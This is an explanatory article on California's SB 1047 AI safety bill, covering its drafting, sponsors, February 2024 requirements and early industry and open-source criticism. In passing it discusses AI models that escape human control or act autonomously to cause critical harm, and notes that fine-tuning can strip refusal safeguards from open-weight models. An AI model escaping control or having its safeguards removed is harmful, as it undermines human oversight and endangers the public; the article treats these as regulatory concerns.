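# The introduction of California's SB 1047 in February 2024

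## Where did SB 1047 come from, and who was behind it?

Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047) was a California bill that would have imposed safety duties on the developers of the largest artificial intelligence models. State Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, filed it on 7 February 2024. Both houses of the Legislature passed a much-amended version in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. Its later title was the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act; the February text had "Systems" instead of "Models".

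### Terms and procedure

A frontier model is one of the largest and most capable AI systems of its time. Developers train it by having computers process an enormous amount of data and adjust the model's internal numbers, called parameters or weights, until its outputs improve. Training compute is the total amount of calculation this takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as a multiplication.

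SB 1047 set its main threshold at 10^26 operations. A data centre running at 10^20 operations per second, the bill's own mark for a very large computing cluster, would take about eleven and a half days at full theoretical speed to reach that threshold. In the launch press release, *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Senator Scott Wiener's office estimated that a training run of that size would cost more than $100 million and produce a system beyond any then in existence. The bill itself had no cost threshold until months later.

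Developers also differ in what they do with a finished model. In 2024 OpenAI kept the weights of the models behind ChatGPT on its own servers and sold access to the models, while Meta and the French company Mistral published the weights of theirs. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it and change it, often by fine-tuning (training it further on new data), and the developer cannot take back copies that others have downloaded.

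A California bill starts in the house of the legislator who introduces it, called its author. The Rules Committee sends it to one or more policy committees, which normally wait thirty days before they act, then hold hearings, propose amendments and vote. Bills that would cost the state money also go through the Appropriations Committee, which can hold the expensive ones on a "suspense file" before deciding which may proceed. If the full house passes the bill, the other house repeats the process, and the first house must vote again on any changes. The governor then signs or vetoes the bill, and a two-thirds vote in each house can override a veto. SB 1047 had its first hearing on 2 April 2024, before the California Senate Judiciary Committee. The committee's analysis, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), covered the text as amended on 20 March.

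### First conversations and SB 294

Wiener's interest dates from the spring of 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT. More than 1,000 researchers and industry leaders had just called for a six-month pause in developing the most advanced systems. In that climate, Wiener began talking to industry experts about legislation, according to the *Los Angeles Times* editorial *Why California should lead on AI regulation*.

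Supporters' accounts agree that Wiener was interested in AI risk before any organisation had a draft bill to offer. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer who helped to draft the bill, told the podcast 80,000 Hours in August 2024 that Wiener had picked up the subject from people in San Francisco, where it often came up at social gatherings. The blog Astral Codex Ten, whose author backed the bill, quotes a *New York Times* report that Wiener attended a series of "A.I. salons" in the city in 2023, and adds an anecdote about a friend of the movement who went to explain AI risk to a state senator. These recollections come from one side and date from after the bill had become famous.

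The first text came out on 13 September 2023 as SB 294, the Safety in Artificial Intelligence Act. It was an intent bill, a short statement of what the Legislature means to do that an author can publish to gather comment before writing the full law. Senator Scott Wiener's office (2023) explained in *Senator Wiener Introduces Safety Framework in Artificial Intelligence Legislation* that such a bill could not move through the usual process so late in the year and that the senator would collect feedback through the autumn. LegiScan's *CA SB294* shows that Wiener put the AI language into an existing bill that September. He had introduced the bill in February 2023, and the Senate had referred it to its housing and local finance committees.

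TIME reported the news first, based on an interview with Wiener the day before. Its report described a bill of less than three pages that left the hardest questions open. The bill would apply to models trained with more than a certain amount of compute, but it did not specify the amount. It would hold those who failed to take precautions liable, but it did not specify whether that meant companies or individual employees. It also did not name an agency to enforce the rules, and Wiener conceded that no California agency could have enforced them at the time.

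What the text did contain was a fairly full list of ambitions, preserved as struck-out language in the California Legislature's *California Senate Bill SB294* (2024):

- Developers at the frontier would submit plans for "responsible scaling", covering the risks they tested for, the safeguards they had and the point at which those safeguards would no longer be enough.
- A reviewing body could audit laboratories whose analysis was unsatisfactory.
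- Developers would have to secure their models against theft, including by foreign states.
- Cloud companies would have to check the identity of customers who bought enough computing power to train an advanced model.
- The state would create CalCompute, a public research cloud based in its universities and colleges.
- The Legislature would take steps against inequality and job losses caused by AI.

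Most of this reappeared in some form in SB 1047, though the last item has no obvious counterpart. The scaling plans reflected ideas then current among AI safety researchers. Wiener's staff had consulted the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studied how to detect dangerous abilities in models. Its founder, Paul Christiano, endorsed SB 294, arguing that laboratories should look for early warning signs and commit in advance to a response.

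Wiener had planned to fill in the details of SB 294 by January 2024. Instead, on 3 January, he replaced its AI language with provisions on health insurers that refuse mental health care to young people, and the Senate passed that bill 31 to 7 on 29 January. The AI proposal came back five weeks after he removed it as SB 1047, a new bill rather than an amended version of SB 294.

### The co-sponsors and the drafting

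In California, a sponsor is an outside organisation that formally backs a bill and often helps to write it. (National newspapers tend to use the word for the legislator, so some reports call Wiener the bill's sponsor.) SB 1047's three sponsors were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California. According to Calvin, Wiener looked for partners after publishing the intent bill, and the three groups then added technical detail to its general aims. Calvin also said that Wiener stayed closely involved in the details instead of leaving them to staff.

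According to *As Congress stalls on AI regulation, sweeping California proposal would set benchmark*, Eric He's 2024 bill analysis for Politico, the Action Fund had the largest part in drafting the regulations, Economic Security California worked mostly on CalCompute, and Encode Justice handled advocacy and lobbying.

The Action Fund is the advocacy arm of the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit that does technical research on large-scale risks from AI. In May 2023 the Center, led by its director Dan Hendrycks, organised a public statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Many leading researchers and company heads signed it. Calvin was the Fund's senior policy counsel. Accounts differ on whether the Center or the Fund helped draft SB 1047, but they refer to much the same people.

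It is less certain how far the bill led to the Fund's creation. *The Conflict of Interest at the Heart of CA's AI Bill* (Gorrell, 2024), a critical article, quotes the Fund's counsel as saying that the Center set it up "partially" because Wiener had made contact and the Center wanted an organization for direct policy work. InfluenceWatch, a website that profiles advocacy groups, dates the Fund's tax determination letter to September 2023, the month the intent bill, SB 294, appeared. If that is right, Wiener and the Center were probably in touch before SB 294 appeared, somewhat earlier than Calvin's account suggests. The bill's opponents later attacked the Center's funding and connections.

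Encode Justice was a youth organisation of about 1,000 high school and college students, founded by Sneha Revanur. Its vice president for political affairs, Sunny Gandhi, told He that young people had a moral claim on legislators, much as in the climate movement, because they would inherit the world AI companies were making. Gandhi also said the sponsors had discussed rules on AI in elections and a right for individuals to sue, but had made a tactical choice to drop both and focus on the gravest harms. Targeting models that did not yet exist, He noted, might also soften the opposition.

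Teri Olle, director of the progressive group Economic Security California, came to the bill worried less about catastrophe than about a few large companies controlling the computing power that everyone else needed. A public cloud, CalCompute, would let a start-up build a model without a technology giant's approval. The group more likely developed this idea than brought it to the bill. CalCompute was already in SB 294, where Wiener's office traced it to a Stanford proposal for a national research cloud, and according to Calvin, the group was approached after that bill. Astral Codex Ten credits the group with the idea and supposes that someone struck a deal to merge two wish lists into one bill, but that account does not fit the dates well.

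Wiener consulted well beyond the sponsors. In an interview with Albergotti (2024), *California leads in U.S. efforts to rein in AI*, he described nearly a year of meetings and "quite a few changes" before the bill was introduced, some suggested by people who leaned towards faster AI development. He had discussed the bill with OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies most likely to fall under it, but would not say whether they supported it. *An Open Letter to the AI Community* (Wiener, 2024) lists three proposals he rejected as too harsh: automatic liability for any damage a model caused, a state licence before release, and lawsuits by members of the public.

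### Filing, announcement and press

Wiener filed the bill on 7 February and announced it on 8 February. Many accounts, including the law firm Akin Gump's note *California Introduces Senate Bill 1047* (2024), give the second date as the date of introduction because that day's press release described the bill as introduced "today". Wiener timed the announcement to coincide with the US Department of Commerce's launch of the AI Safety Institute Consortium, a body for developing ways to measure and evaluate AI systems. His office presented SB 1047 as a way to write the resulting best practices into California law.

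The main newspaper report of the launch was in The Washington Post, and a trade site reprinted it as *California Lawmaker Unveils Landmark AI Bill* (2024). The report said the Center for AI Safety had helped draft the bill. It also described a national increase in AI legislation, citing an industry count of 407 active AI bills in 44 states, up from 191 the previous September. The TIME report sometimes cited for the launch is from September 2023 and is about SB 294. TIME wrote about SB 1047 later in 2024 but seems not to have covered its introduction.

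The press release carried six endorsements from outside the sponsoring groups. The best-known endorsers were Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for their work on the neural networks behind modern AI. Hinton called for "legislation with real teeth" and thought California, where the technology had taken off, was a natural place to start. Bengio saw the bill as a major step towards requirements he had recommended to legislators.

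Two endorsers had national security backgrounds. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, welcomed the bill as a continuation of federal policy. Andrew Weber, a former assistant secretary of defense responsible for nuclear, chemical and biological defence programmes, said developers needed strong cybersecurity because an adversary that stole a powerful model from a leading laboratory would put everyone at risk.

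Supporters from the start-up world included Evan Conrad of the San Francisco Compute Company, who liked the bill's support for academic research and young firms. Another was Eric Ries, who co-founded Answer.AI and wrote *The Lean Startup*. He wanted "massive labs" to take basic precautions and smaller companies to be spared the burden. The list of supporters was broad for a state bill, but it included none of the large developers that the bill was meant to regulate.

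### Wiener's case for a state law

Wiener repeatedly said that he would have preferred a federal law. Congress had held hearings and produced several proposals but had passed none, and Wiener told the Post that he did not expect a law soon. California had acted before when Congress had not. Wiener wrote the state's 2018 net neutrality law, and that same year California passed a consumer privacy act while Congress was still debating one. Software trade groups saw the flood of state bills as a reason to pass a federal law instead. Craig Albright of BSA, which represents Microsoft and IBM among others, argued in the same report that companies and consumers needed one strong national law.

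Wiener's favourite analogy for AI was social media. He argued in 2023 that society had let those platforms spread before anyone assessed the risks, and that repeating the mistake with AI would do far more harm. The analogy supports acting early, but it offers little guidance on what to require of a technology whose worst harms are still hypothetical.

Wiener and the sponsors pointed to companies' existing promises as a basis for the bill's rules. In July 2023 seven firms, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, had made voluntary commitments to the White House to test their models for serious risks and protect them from theft. Calvin described SB 1047 as turning such promises into law, with consequences for breaking them. Albergotti asked Wiener why regulation was needed if fear of lawsuits already made companies cautious. Wiener replied that nobody outside the companies knew exactly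 what they were doing, and that there had been concern about inadequate safety protocols at one large corporation, which he did not name. The bill would leave existing liability law in place and add a statement of the care developers were expected to take before anything went wrong.

The other model was President Joe Biden's executive order on AI of 30 October 2023. It used emergency powers to make developers report safety test results to the federal government, and its reporting threshold for large models was the same 10^26 operations that Wiener adopted. Calvin said the order and the bill shared three concerns: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and AI systems that escape human control. SB 1047 went further by requiring developers to run safety tests, guard against hacking and protect whistleblowers.

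In February 2024, Wiener's office called the executive order's future doubtful. In June, with Donald Trump running for a second term, Wiener told Semafor that California needed a statute because any president could change the order (*AI safety bill driven by fears Trump would reverse efforts*, 2024). Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office and almost four months after SB 1047 failed.

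## What did the bill require when it was introduced?

### Covered models

The State of California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), as Wiener filed it on 7 February 2024, put most of its duties on the developers of "covered models". A model was covered if its developer trained it with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations "in 2024", the same figure as in President Biden's executive order. A model trained with less compute was also covered if it could reasonably be expected to perform about as well on the benchmarks (standard tests) commonly used to measure leading models. The definition also included any model that fell below "the relevant threshold" on a particular benchmark but was "of otherwise similar general capability".

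The clause on general capability was loosely worded. The bill did not define general capability, set a threshold for it on any benchmark, or name anyone to judge it.

The performance test posed a different problem because no known model had crossed 10^26 operations in February 2024. According to *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), a report by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI training, the first was Grok-3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released a year later. A developer therefore could not look up the scores of a model above the threshold and would have had to predict them. Such predictions are rough. When Epoch AI used benchmark scores to estimate the training compute of models whose compute it already knew, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

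The words "in 2024" are ambiguous. They could limit the compute test to models trained that year, which would make little sense in a bill that would normally have taken effect in January 2025. They could also set the standard at the performance achievable with 10^26 operations in 2024, so that a later model that matched it with less compute would still count. In spring 2024, Wiener agreed to delete the words, which the California Senate Judiciary Committee described as a leftover from earlier drafting.

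A "developer" was anyone who created, owned or otherwise had responsibility for a model. The definition excluded cloud platforms, end users and companies that only built applications on someone else's model. It had no exemption for universities, small companies or open-weight developers. The bill defined an open-source model as one that is freely available and that anyone may modify and redistribute, but it did not use the term in the developers' safety duties.

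Those duties fell on whoever trained the original model. Someone who made a derivative model, which could be a copy, altered or not, or a combination of the model with other software, did not have to repeat the safety process. But the original developer had to consider what others might do with the model.

### Hazardous capabilities

The safety process was about preventing four kinds of "critical harm":

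- the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon in a way that causes mass casualties;
- at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, in one incident or several related ones;
- at least $500 million of damage by a model that acts autonomously in a way that would break California's Penal Code if a human did it;
- other threats to public safety and security of comparable severity.

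A covered model had a "hazardous capability" if someone could use it to enable one of these harms in a way that would be significantly more difficult without a covered model. A chatbot that only repeated a chemistry textbook would not qualify, because the reader could have used the textbook. A model could still qualify if a rival's covered model gave the same help, because the comparison was with having no covered model.

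The definition also included capabilities that appeared only after outside experts fine-tuned or otherwise modified the model to bring them out. Developers usually train models to refuse dangerous requests, but further training can undo this. Under the bill, a model that refused such requests could still count as having the capability. The bill listed possible modifications, including removing safeguards, giving the model new tools or data, and building it into other software.

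### Before training

The bill required a company to decide, before training a covered model from scratch, whether it could make a positive safety determination. To make one, the company had to be able to "reasonably exclude" the possibility that the model had a hazardous capability or came close to having one, after allowing for a margin of safety and for later modifications. Because the model did not exist yet, the evidence would have to come from earlier models and from forecasts.

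The bill offered a shortcut to companies that were not building the world's most capable model. A company could make the determination if its planned model would score lower on every relevant benchmark than either a model that already had one or a model outside the bill's scope that "manifestly lacks hazardous capabilities".

If the company made the determination, it had to send the proposed Frontier Model Division a certificate, under penalty of perjury, explaining the basis for it. The company was then exempt from most of the remaining safety duties, but it still had to report incidents.

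The certificate gave no protection if the determination was unreasonable, meaning that the developer had overlooked foreseeable risks or weaknesses in its testing and reached an inaccurate result. A risk was foreseeable if, by the time of release, it had been identified by any developer of a comparable model, the federal AI Safety Institute, the Division, or a testing or standards organisation that the Institute or the Division cited. A company could therefore sign its certificate before training and have it judged months later by what others had learned in the meantime, and the text did not require another developer to have published its finding.

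A company that could not make the determination could still train its model. It did not need a licence or the state's approval, but before starting it had to:

- protect the model against theft, misuse, unsafe modification and accidental release or escape of its weights, including against well-resourced attackers such as foreign intelligence services;
- be able to carry out a full shutdown promptly;
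- implement all "covered guidance";
- write a safety and security protocol, follow it, and give the Division a copy.

A full shutdown meant stopping the model, all its copies and all its derivatives on every machine in the custody, control or possession of "a person", including rented machines. Covered guidance included applicable guidance from the Frontier Model Division and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. It also included industry best practices, practices that academic or nonprofit experts commonly recognised, and applicable safety standards from standards organisations. Developers had to implement all of it, so their obligations could grow without a new vote in the Legislature. The text had no rule for resolving conflicts between pieces of guidance.

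The protocol, which was the company's own safety plan, had to give "reasonable assurance" that the company would not produce a model with a hazardous capability, or that its safeguards would be enough to prevent critical harm from one. It had to name the tests and results that would justify a positive safety determination, and describe them in enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests. The tests had to include attempts by outside experts to bring out dangerous abilities through fine-tuning. The protocol also had to describe the conditions that would require a full shutdown.

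The company had to make senior staff responsible for carrying out the protocol and had to conduct audits, using outside auditors "as appropriate". It also had to review the protocol every year and send the Division any revised version within ten business days.

Even with all this in place, the company could not begin training if there was still an "unreasonable risk" that a person, or the model itself, could use the model's hazardous capabilities to cause a critical harm. The bill did not define unreasonable risk, and the company would be the first to judge whether a risk was unreasonable.

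### After training and release

After training, the company had to test the model and decide again whether it could make a positive safety determination. If it could, it had to send the Division its reasons, its test methods and the results. The deadline was confusingly worded as "within 90 days and no more than 30 days after" the start of commercial, public or widespread use. This probably meant within 90 days of the determination, but no later than 30 days after release.

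If the tests did not rule out a hazardous capability, the company could release the model only after putting in place reasonable safeguards. These had to prevent people from using the model or a derivative to cause a critical harm, and from making a derivative that was then used to cause one. The company also had to ensure, as far as reasonably possible, that investigators could trace the model's actions, and any resulting critical harm, to the model and the user responsible. It had to set reasonable requirements for anyone developing a derivative. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, it could not release the model.

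These duties continued after release. A company without a positive safety determination had to certify its compliance every year, with the signature of its chief technology officer or someone more senior. The certification had to describe the model's known or possible hazardous capabilities, give the test results and assess the risk that the company's protocol would be insufficient. The words "under penalty of perjury" appear only in the clause on the pre-training certificate, although the bill's official summary also mentions perjury alongside the annual certification.

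The bill required every developer of a covered model, with or without a determination, to report safety incidents to the Division, even if nobody was hurt. Developers had to report within 72 hours of learning of an incident or having good reason to believe that one had happened. Incidents included theft, unauthorised access, malicious use or escape of the model's weights; a critical failure of the controls that limited access to a hazardous capability; unauthorised use of such a capability; and a "sustained sequence of unsafe behavior" by the model that no user had asked for.

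### Enforcement

Only the state Attorney General could sue under the bill, and was required to do so ("shall commence a civil action") if there was reasonable cause to believe that someone was violating it. Individuals could still sue under existing law.

Under the bill's February text, a court could issue an injunction, including an order to delete a model and its weights, only in response to harm or an imminent risk or threat to public safety. This condition did not apply to damages for people who had suffered harm, full shutdown orders or civil penalties, which a court could also order. In the California Senate Judiciary Committee's summary of the March version, the condition also covered damages and shutdown orders.

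The bill capped penalties at 10 percent of the model's development costs, excluding labour, for a first violation and 30 percent for a later one. For a model with $100 million in such costs, the maximums were $10 million and $30 million. These sums are much smaller than the $500 million of damage in the bill's definition of critical harm, but a court could also award damages, which the bill did not limit.

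Affiliated companies would also share liability for the full amount owed if they had purposely and unreasonably structured themselves to limit or avoid liability and that structure would frustrate a court order or the recovery of penalties.

Much of the information needed to enforce the bill would have to come from inside the companies. Under the bill, a developer could not stop employees from reporting suspected breaches of the safety duties to the Attorney General, or punish them for doing so, and it had to inform everyone working on covered models of these rights. The Attorney General could publish a complaint, or a summary of it, if that served the public interest.

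### Cloud operators, prices and the state's role

The bill placed a smaller set of duties on data centres. It defined a computing cluster as a set of machines linked by fast networking with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second. Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip in early 2024, performs roughly 10^15 operations per second at the precision common in training, so a cluster of that size would need about 100,000 of them. By comparison, Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites leaked data suggesting that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 older chips, each about a third as fast.

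At its theoretical maximum speed, such a cluster would reach the compute threshold in 10^6 seconds, or about eleven and a half days. Real training runs are slower. At 40 percent of the maximum, the run would take about 29 days.

When a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model, the operator had to record the customer's identity, business purpose, means of payment and contact details, along with the IP address and time of each access. It had to check this information every year and keep records for seven years. It also had to assess whether the customer intended to "deploy" a covered model, although the duty began with the amount of compute needed to train one. Operators needed their own means of carrying out a full shutdown in an emergency. The maximum penalty was based on a model's cost, which fitted operators poorly because one that failed to check a customer might have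 no model of its own.

The bill also included requirements that concerned market power more than catastrophic risk. Cluster operators, and developers that sold access to covered models, had to publish uniform price schedules and avoid unlawful discrimination and anti-competitive conduct.

A new office inside the California Department of Technology, the Frontier Model Division, would have administered these requirements. It would review the annual certifications, publish summaries and anonymised incident reports, advise the Attorney General on possible violations and issue safety standards. It could also accredit outside firms, for three years at a time, to certify that developers met those standards. The Division could charge fees up to the reasonable cost of its work, but could spend the money only after the Legislature appropriated it.

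The Division would also advise on which AI events might amount to a state of emergency, and appoint a committee to advise the governor on when to declare one. It would draft model jury instructions for lawsuits by people injured by a model's hazardous capability. In drafting them, the Division would have to consider how rigorous the developer's protocol was, how it compared with those of similar companies, and whether following it might have prevented the harm. A careful protocol could therefore have helped a company in court, though the bill did not make it a complete defence.

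The bill would have created an advisory committee on open-source AI, with no power to exempt anyone from the bill's requirements. The committee would have written evaluation guidelines for open-source models without hazardous capabilities, studied incentives such as tax credits for models the bill did not cover, and advised on future policy.

The bill left most details of CalCompute, the public research cloud, undecided. The Department of Technology would hire consultants from groups such as national laboratories and public universities to work out who could use it, which projects it would support and how to build it. The bill gave no size or budget for the cloud, and the CalCompute section would take effect only if the Legislature funded it in a budget act.

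### How the 10^26 line has aged

When Wiener filed the bill, the largest known models were below its compute threshold of 10^26 operations. Epoch AI estimates that training took 2.1 × 10^25 operations for GPT-4, about a fifth of the threshold, and 5 × 10^25 for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, or half. Epoch's table, which runs to mid-2025, lists two models above the threshold, Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10^26 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10^26, though Epoch calls the Claude figure speculative.

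In May 2025, Epoch AI projected that about 30 notable models would be trained with more than 10^26 operations by the start of 2027 (10 in its conservative scenario and 80 in its aggressive one), and more than 200 by the start of 2030. But Transformer reported that GPT-5, released in the summer of 2025, used less compute than its predecessor in pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training. Companies were short of chips and had found ways to improve models with less compute in the later stages. The largest runs have since grown again. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cited a *New York Times* figure of nearly 10^27 operations for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, almost ten times the bill's threshold.

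California used the same number in SB 53, a narrower AI safety law that it passed in 2025. SB 53 also settled a point that the February text left out. According to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), the total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) as well as the original run.

Some of the most capable models now fall below the threshold of 10^26 operations. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year were trained with less computation than this, including some that advanced the frontier, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) on the Chinese technology site IT之家. McCandlish attributed many recent gains to better algorithms and said that a rule based on this threshold alone could overlook powerful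 models. Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 since June 2026. According to a post by backslashN on the forum LessWrong, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), the figures include the later stages of training. A commenter there pointed out that the disclosure covers "most" models, so the largest Claude models may still be above the threshold.

The February text was less exposed to this problem than a rule based on compute alone. Its performance test would probably have covered many of these efficient models, since they outperform anything that 10^26 operations could have produced in 2024. But if "in 2024" fixed the standard at that year's level, the test would have covered more and cheaper models every year as training methods improved. Some would have come from companies that could never have afforded the $100 million training run Wiener's office had in mind.

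## How did industry and open-source developers first respond?

### A quiet start

The first response was milder than Wiener had expected. He told Albergotti on 23 February that he had braced for people to start yelling at him, "and that has not happened". Even those who wanted faster AI development did not seem to hate the bill. He said more people were angry about his proposal to put speed limiters in new cars.

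In the week the bill was filed, Dean Ball, a policy analyst then at the Hoover Institution, attacked it in *California's Effort to Strangle AI*, published in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes weekly reviews of AI news, answered him in *On the Proposed California SB 1047*, and Ball replied with *A Rebuttal to Zvi Mowshowitz*. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, also opposed the bill that month in *California's Bill to Regulate Frontier AI Models Undercuts More Sensible Federal Efforts*.

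A much wider reaction came in the last days of April. Mowshowitz's article for the magazine Asterisk, *Why Is Everyone Suddenly Furious About AI Regulation?*, described a burst of objections on Twitter and Substack after months of little attention. His *Q&A on Proposed SB 1047* (2024), published on 2 May, traced the burst to a claim he thought was wrong, that the Legislature had "fast tracked" the bill. The dates support him, because the bill moved at an ordinary pace. According to LegiScan's *CA SB1047*, the first committee vote came on 2 April, almost eight weeks after filing, and the second on 23 April, with a third committee still to come. Two votes without a "no" may, however, have persuaded opponents that the bill could pass.

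Campaigners also spread false claims about the bill. Alliance for the Future, an advocacy group led by Brian Chau, claimed in a call to action that the proposed Frontier Model Division would have "police powers" and could jail developers for doing AI research. The Division would have had no power to enforce the bill.

Critics were responding to different versions of the bill. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* lists amended versions dated 20 March, 8 April, 16 April, 30 April and 16 May. Ball, Mowshowitz and ITIF wrote about the introduced text in February, while later criticism was mostly about the April versions. By then the "positive safety determination" had become a "limited duty exemption", which worked in much the same way.

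### Supporters and opponents at the first hearing

For the hearing on 2 April, the Judiciary Committee listed 41 organisations in support, including the three co-sponsors, and nine in opposition. Many supporters, such as Redwood Research, FAR AI and student groups at Harvard and MIT, worked on AI safety. Others were small technology companies and investors, including Elicit, Imbue and Mythos Ventures. The committee's summary mentioned "labor organizations", but the list has only one, a district council of iron workers.

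All nine opponents were trade or business associations. The California Chamber of Commerce led a coalition of them, and Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, wrote separately. No organisation of open-source developers appears on either list. The committee approved the bill with nine Democratic votes, and its two Republicans did not vote, according to Plural Policy's *Vote on SB 1047* (2024).

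OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta were also missing from both lists, and none of the four seems to have taken a public position by May. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, found none when he reviewed the debate in *Asterisk/Zvi on California's AI Bill*. Large companies were willing to take sides on other state AI bills. Microsoft and Workday, for example, endorsed a California proposal on automated decision tools that February. Google and Meta were still represented among the nine opponents through their membership in the Computer and Communications Industry Association.

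The committee countered the opposition by citing the companies' earlier statements. It quoted OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who had told the US Senate in 2023 that companies building the most powerful models should meet safety requirements, including testing before release.

### Start-ups and open-weight models

Ball objected mainly to the performance test for models trained with less compute. Open-source developers compete by matching large models at lower cost. By early 2024, they were matching or beating GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, almost every week with far fewer parameters. Ball expected the test to apply to start-ups as this continued, and concluded that the bill would "effectively outlaw all new open source AI models".

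That conclusion also depended on the safety determination, which had to account for later modifications. Anyone can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model. Ball gave the example of a hacker with poor English who poses as the IT director of a wastewater plant and asks for an email telling staff to reset their passwords. The request looks innocent, and the hacker adds the malicious link himself. GPT-4 wrote the email when Ball tried it. Ball added that Apple could not guarantee that nobody would use a MacBook to cause serious harm.

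Mowshowitz replied that at most three existing models would qualify: GPT-4, Gemini Ultra and possibly Claude. None of them had open weights. Most open models were modified versions of other models, so their makers would have no safety duties. Among open developers, Meta and Mistral might have to worry later, but "not small start-ups".

Ball conceded that he should have written "open-source foundation models", meaning models trained from scratch. But he argued that the freedom to modify such models would be worth little if nobody could lawfully publish new ones. He also pointed out that Mistral was itself a start-up, less than a year old and probably with fewer than 50 employees.

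No known model had reached 10^26 operations, so the bill would not have banned any existing open model, and Mowshowitz's count of three was probably too high. He put it at zero in his Asterisk article. But the text had no exemption for small companies. At a hearing on 23 April, transcribed in CalMatters' *Senate Standing Committee on Governmental Organization* (2024), Wiener said that Imbue, a start-up that supported the bill, would be subject to it. He had said in his launch message that the standards applied "only to the largest models, not startups".

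The email example is weaker, because the bill counted a capability as hazardous only if it made a major attack significantly easier than it would be without a covered model. GPT-4 was below the compute threshold and could already write the email, so a covered model that did the same would have added little. Alexander still thought the bill should be clearer about how much help with a cyberattack was too much.

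Whether developers could keep releasing models openly depended mostly on what later models could do. A developer that could not rule out hazardous capabilities needed safeguards before release, and nobody knows how to make safeguards last once others have the weights. Alexander accepted that companies might therefore have to stop publishing their best models once those models could help build nuclear weapons, and he thought that sounded good. People who doubted that such models were coming, or who valued openness more, saw the same rule as a ban on open release.

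On 29 April, Jeremy Howard, chief executive of the AI research company Answer.AI, made the case for openness to the bill's authors in *SB-1047 will stifle open-source AI and decrease safety* (Howard, 2024). He argued that a model is a general-purpose tool, like a word processor or a web browser, and that its maker cannot ensure nobody misuses it. If the law made developers liable for misuse, he argued, only large companies with legal teams would build such tools. He thought this would also reduce safety, because fewer outside experts could examine the models and a few companies would control them. He wanted the state to regulate high-risk uses of AI, in areas like health care, criminal justice and critical infrastructure, instead of its development.

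Howard marked the letter as a personal submission, not an official statement by Answer.AI. His co-founder, Eric Ries, had endorsed the bill at its launch. Howard said the definition of a covered model might include many low-risk open models, but did not name any. His alternative would work for hospitals and courts, which a regulator can inspect. It would do less against a criminal who runs a downloaded model in private, the kind of case the bill was written for.

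Critics had a better point about derivative models. Jon Askonas of the Foundation for American Innovation complained that open-source developers would "assume indefinite liability for any adversarial re-training of their model". Chamber of Progress quoted him on a later campaign page, *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*. He overstated the scope of the liability, since the bill covered only critical harms. But the bill set no limit on how much extra training a derivative could receive. Someone could take a weak open model and spend heavily to make it dangerous, and the original developer would still be responsible.

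Mowshowitz called this the bill's most serious flaw. He proposed that a model should stop counting as a derivative once the extra training used 25 percent of the original compute or 10^26 operations, whichever was lower. The new developer would then take over the duties.

He also objected to measuring a model's hazardous capabilities against having no covered model. Once people used such models every day, he argued, almost any complex task would be harder without one, so ordinary office help might seem hazardous. He suggested comparing the model with covered models already known to be safe.

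### Certifying safety before training

The coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce argued that the bill would stop companies from training frontier models. It described a "perpetual catch-22" in which a developer has to train a model before testing it, but could not begin training until it had certified that the model was safe.

The Judiciary Committee rejected this reading. The bill required a developer to "determine whether it can make a positive safety determination". A developer that could not make one could still train the model if it first put the required protections in place. The committee expected most developers of such powerful models to take this route.

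The wording supports the committee, but the second route had its own difficulties. ITIF called it a "nine-step regulatory regime" and thought it entirely impractical. One step barred developers from training a model if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. Alexander, who supported the bill, said this made less sense than its other rules because a developer would have to judge the danger of a model that did not yet exist. Mowshowitz had written in February that he saw no precautionary rule that applied before training. Ball correctly replied that there was one, quoting the bill's list of duties.

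The coalition had a stronger case when it complained that the bill was vague. It asked what would count as "industry best practices" and which bodies were "standards setting organizations", since developers had to follow both. It also predicted that the compute threshold would be obsolete within a year, and argued that a small malicious model could be more dangerous than a large responsible one. The committee agreed that the language on guidance was "arguably overly vague" and asked who would choose the benchmarks for the performance test. Wiener had deliberately left the guidance open-ended because the field was changing, but he promised to clarify both the guidance and the test.

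### Perjury

Ball read the pre-training certificate, which developers had to sign under penalty of perjury, as making it a felony to be wrong about a model's safety. ITIF feared that a developer could be charged with a felony if someone later misused its model in a way it had not predicted. In an April email, published by the economics blog Marginal Revolution as *Dean Ball on the new California AI bill*, Ball asked whether Steve Jobs and Steve Wozniak would have founded Apple if they had needed to guarantee, under threat of jail, that nobody would use their computers for serious crimes.

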